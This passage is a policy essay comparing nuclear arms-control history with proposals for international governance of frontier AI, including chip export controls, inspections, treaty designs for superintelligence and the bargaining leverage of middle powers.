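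Harold Macmillan, Britain's prime minister, came closest to slowing the arms race. He pressed Eisenhower and Kennedy for a test ban, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. But the superpowers moved their tests underground and kept developing new warheads. Large cuts to their arsenals came only as the Cold War ended, when both superpowers wanted them.

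Ireland, Austria and Mexico were among the leading supporters of a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017. The treaty took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Its supporters argue that it will gradually make the weapons less acceptable, as earlier treaties did for landmines. So far it has not obliged any nuclear power to dismantle a warhead, because the nuclear powers want nothing that requires its supporters' signatures.

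### What AI writers take from the nuclear precedents

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that much of the nuclear governance system could work for AI. An international agency would set safety standards and check national regulators. Countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. Access to chips would then be the reward for accepting oversight, as access to civilian nuclear technology was under the NPT.

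Belfield argues that frontier AI is easier to control than nuclear material in one respect, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts each have 6 to 59. Frontier training also needs huge, visible data centres. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers needed less compute or could spread training across many sites. Chip controls would also do nothing about open-weight models already in circulation.

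Inspectors might also spend their time in the wrong places. Under a chip agreement, they might examine data centres in Canada and Japan closely while the US government decided how strictly to regulate its own developers. Middle powers that supply the chip industry would have good reason to demand equal inspections before they joined.

Finke puts more weight on fear, arguing that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they considered nuclear war an unacceptable danger. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. Fear helps explain why a treaty existed, but West Germany and Japan still bargained hard over its terms. A government could likewise believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its companies' data centres.

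The two most detailed treaty plans for superintelligence differ on who should start. Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China control from the beginning, which is close to how the NPT came about. The coalition plan by Amadori and colleagues would begin with other countries, as the 2017 ban treaty did, but would add trade penalties and other pressure. Nuclear history suggests that the first approach is more likely to get superpowers to join, but also that other states should settle what they will get in return before they sign.

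### Where the comparison fails

Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments controlled the American and Soviet bomb programmes. Middle powers therefore have an option Attlee did not have. They can deal directly with a developer, as AISI has, as long as the US government does not strongly object.

Restraint on AI would sacrifice more civilian benefits than restraint on nuclear weapons did. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could keep its power stations, and inspectors could check whether it was diverting fuel. The same AI model can repair a hospital's software or attack it. A limit on training compute would be easier to check than a limit on use, but it would also hold back useful models.

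AI also changes faster than nuclear technology did. Aiken's proposal took ten years to become a treaty. At its recent pace, world AI compute grows nearly 11-fold every two years, so technical limits could be out of date before negotiators agreed on them. Britain's route back to cooperation would also be harder to repeat. Britain could catch up after six years alone because a bomb design remains useful for decades, but a laboratory that reached today's frontier in 2032 would have little to offer its American rivals.

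Above all, middle powers now gain little leverage by promising not to build frontier models. In the 1960s the superpowers wanted West Germany and Japan to promise not to build nuclear weapons, which both could have built within a few years. Neither Washington nor Beijing needs to offer middle powers concessions for a similar promise about AI, because neither expects them to succeed in building a frontier model soon.

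That would change if the superpowers limited their own development. Suppose the United States and China agree to cap training, and the cap is worth $50 billion to each of them if Norland joins but only $10 billion if it stays out, because developers could move there. Norland's signature, which is worth almost nothing while the race continues, would then be worth up to $40 billion to each superpower, and Norland would lose little by withholding it unless they retaliated. Norland could delay ratification, as West Germany did, until American and Chinese laboratories accepted the same inspections as its own.
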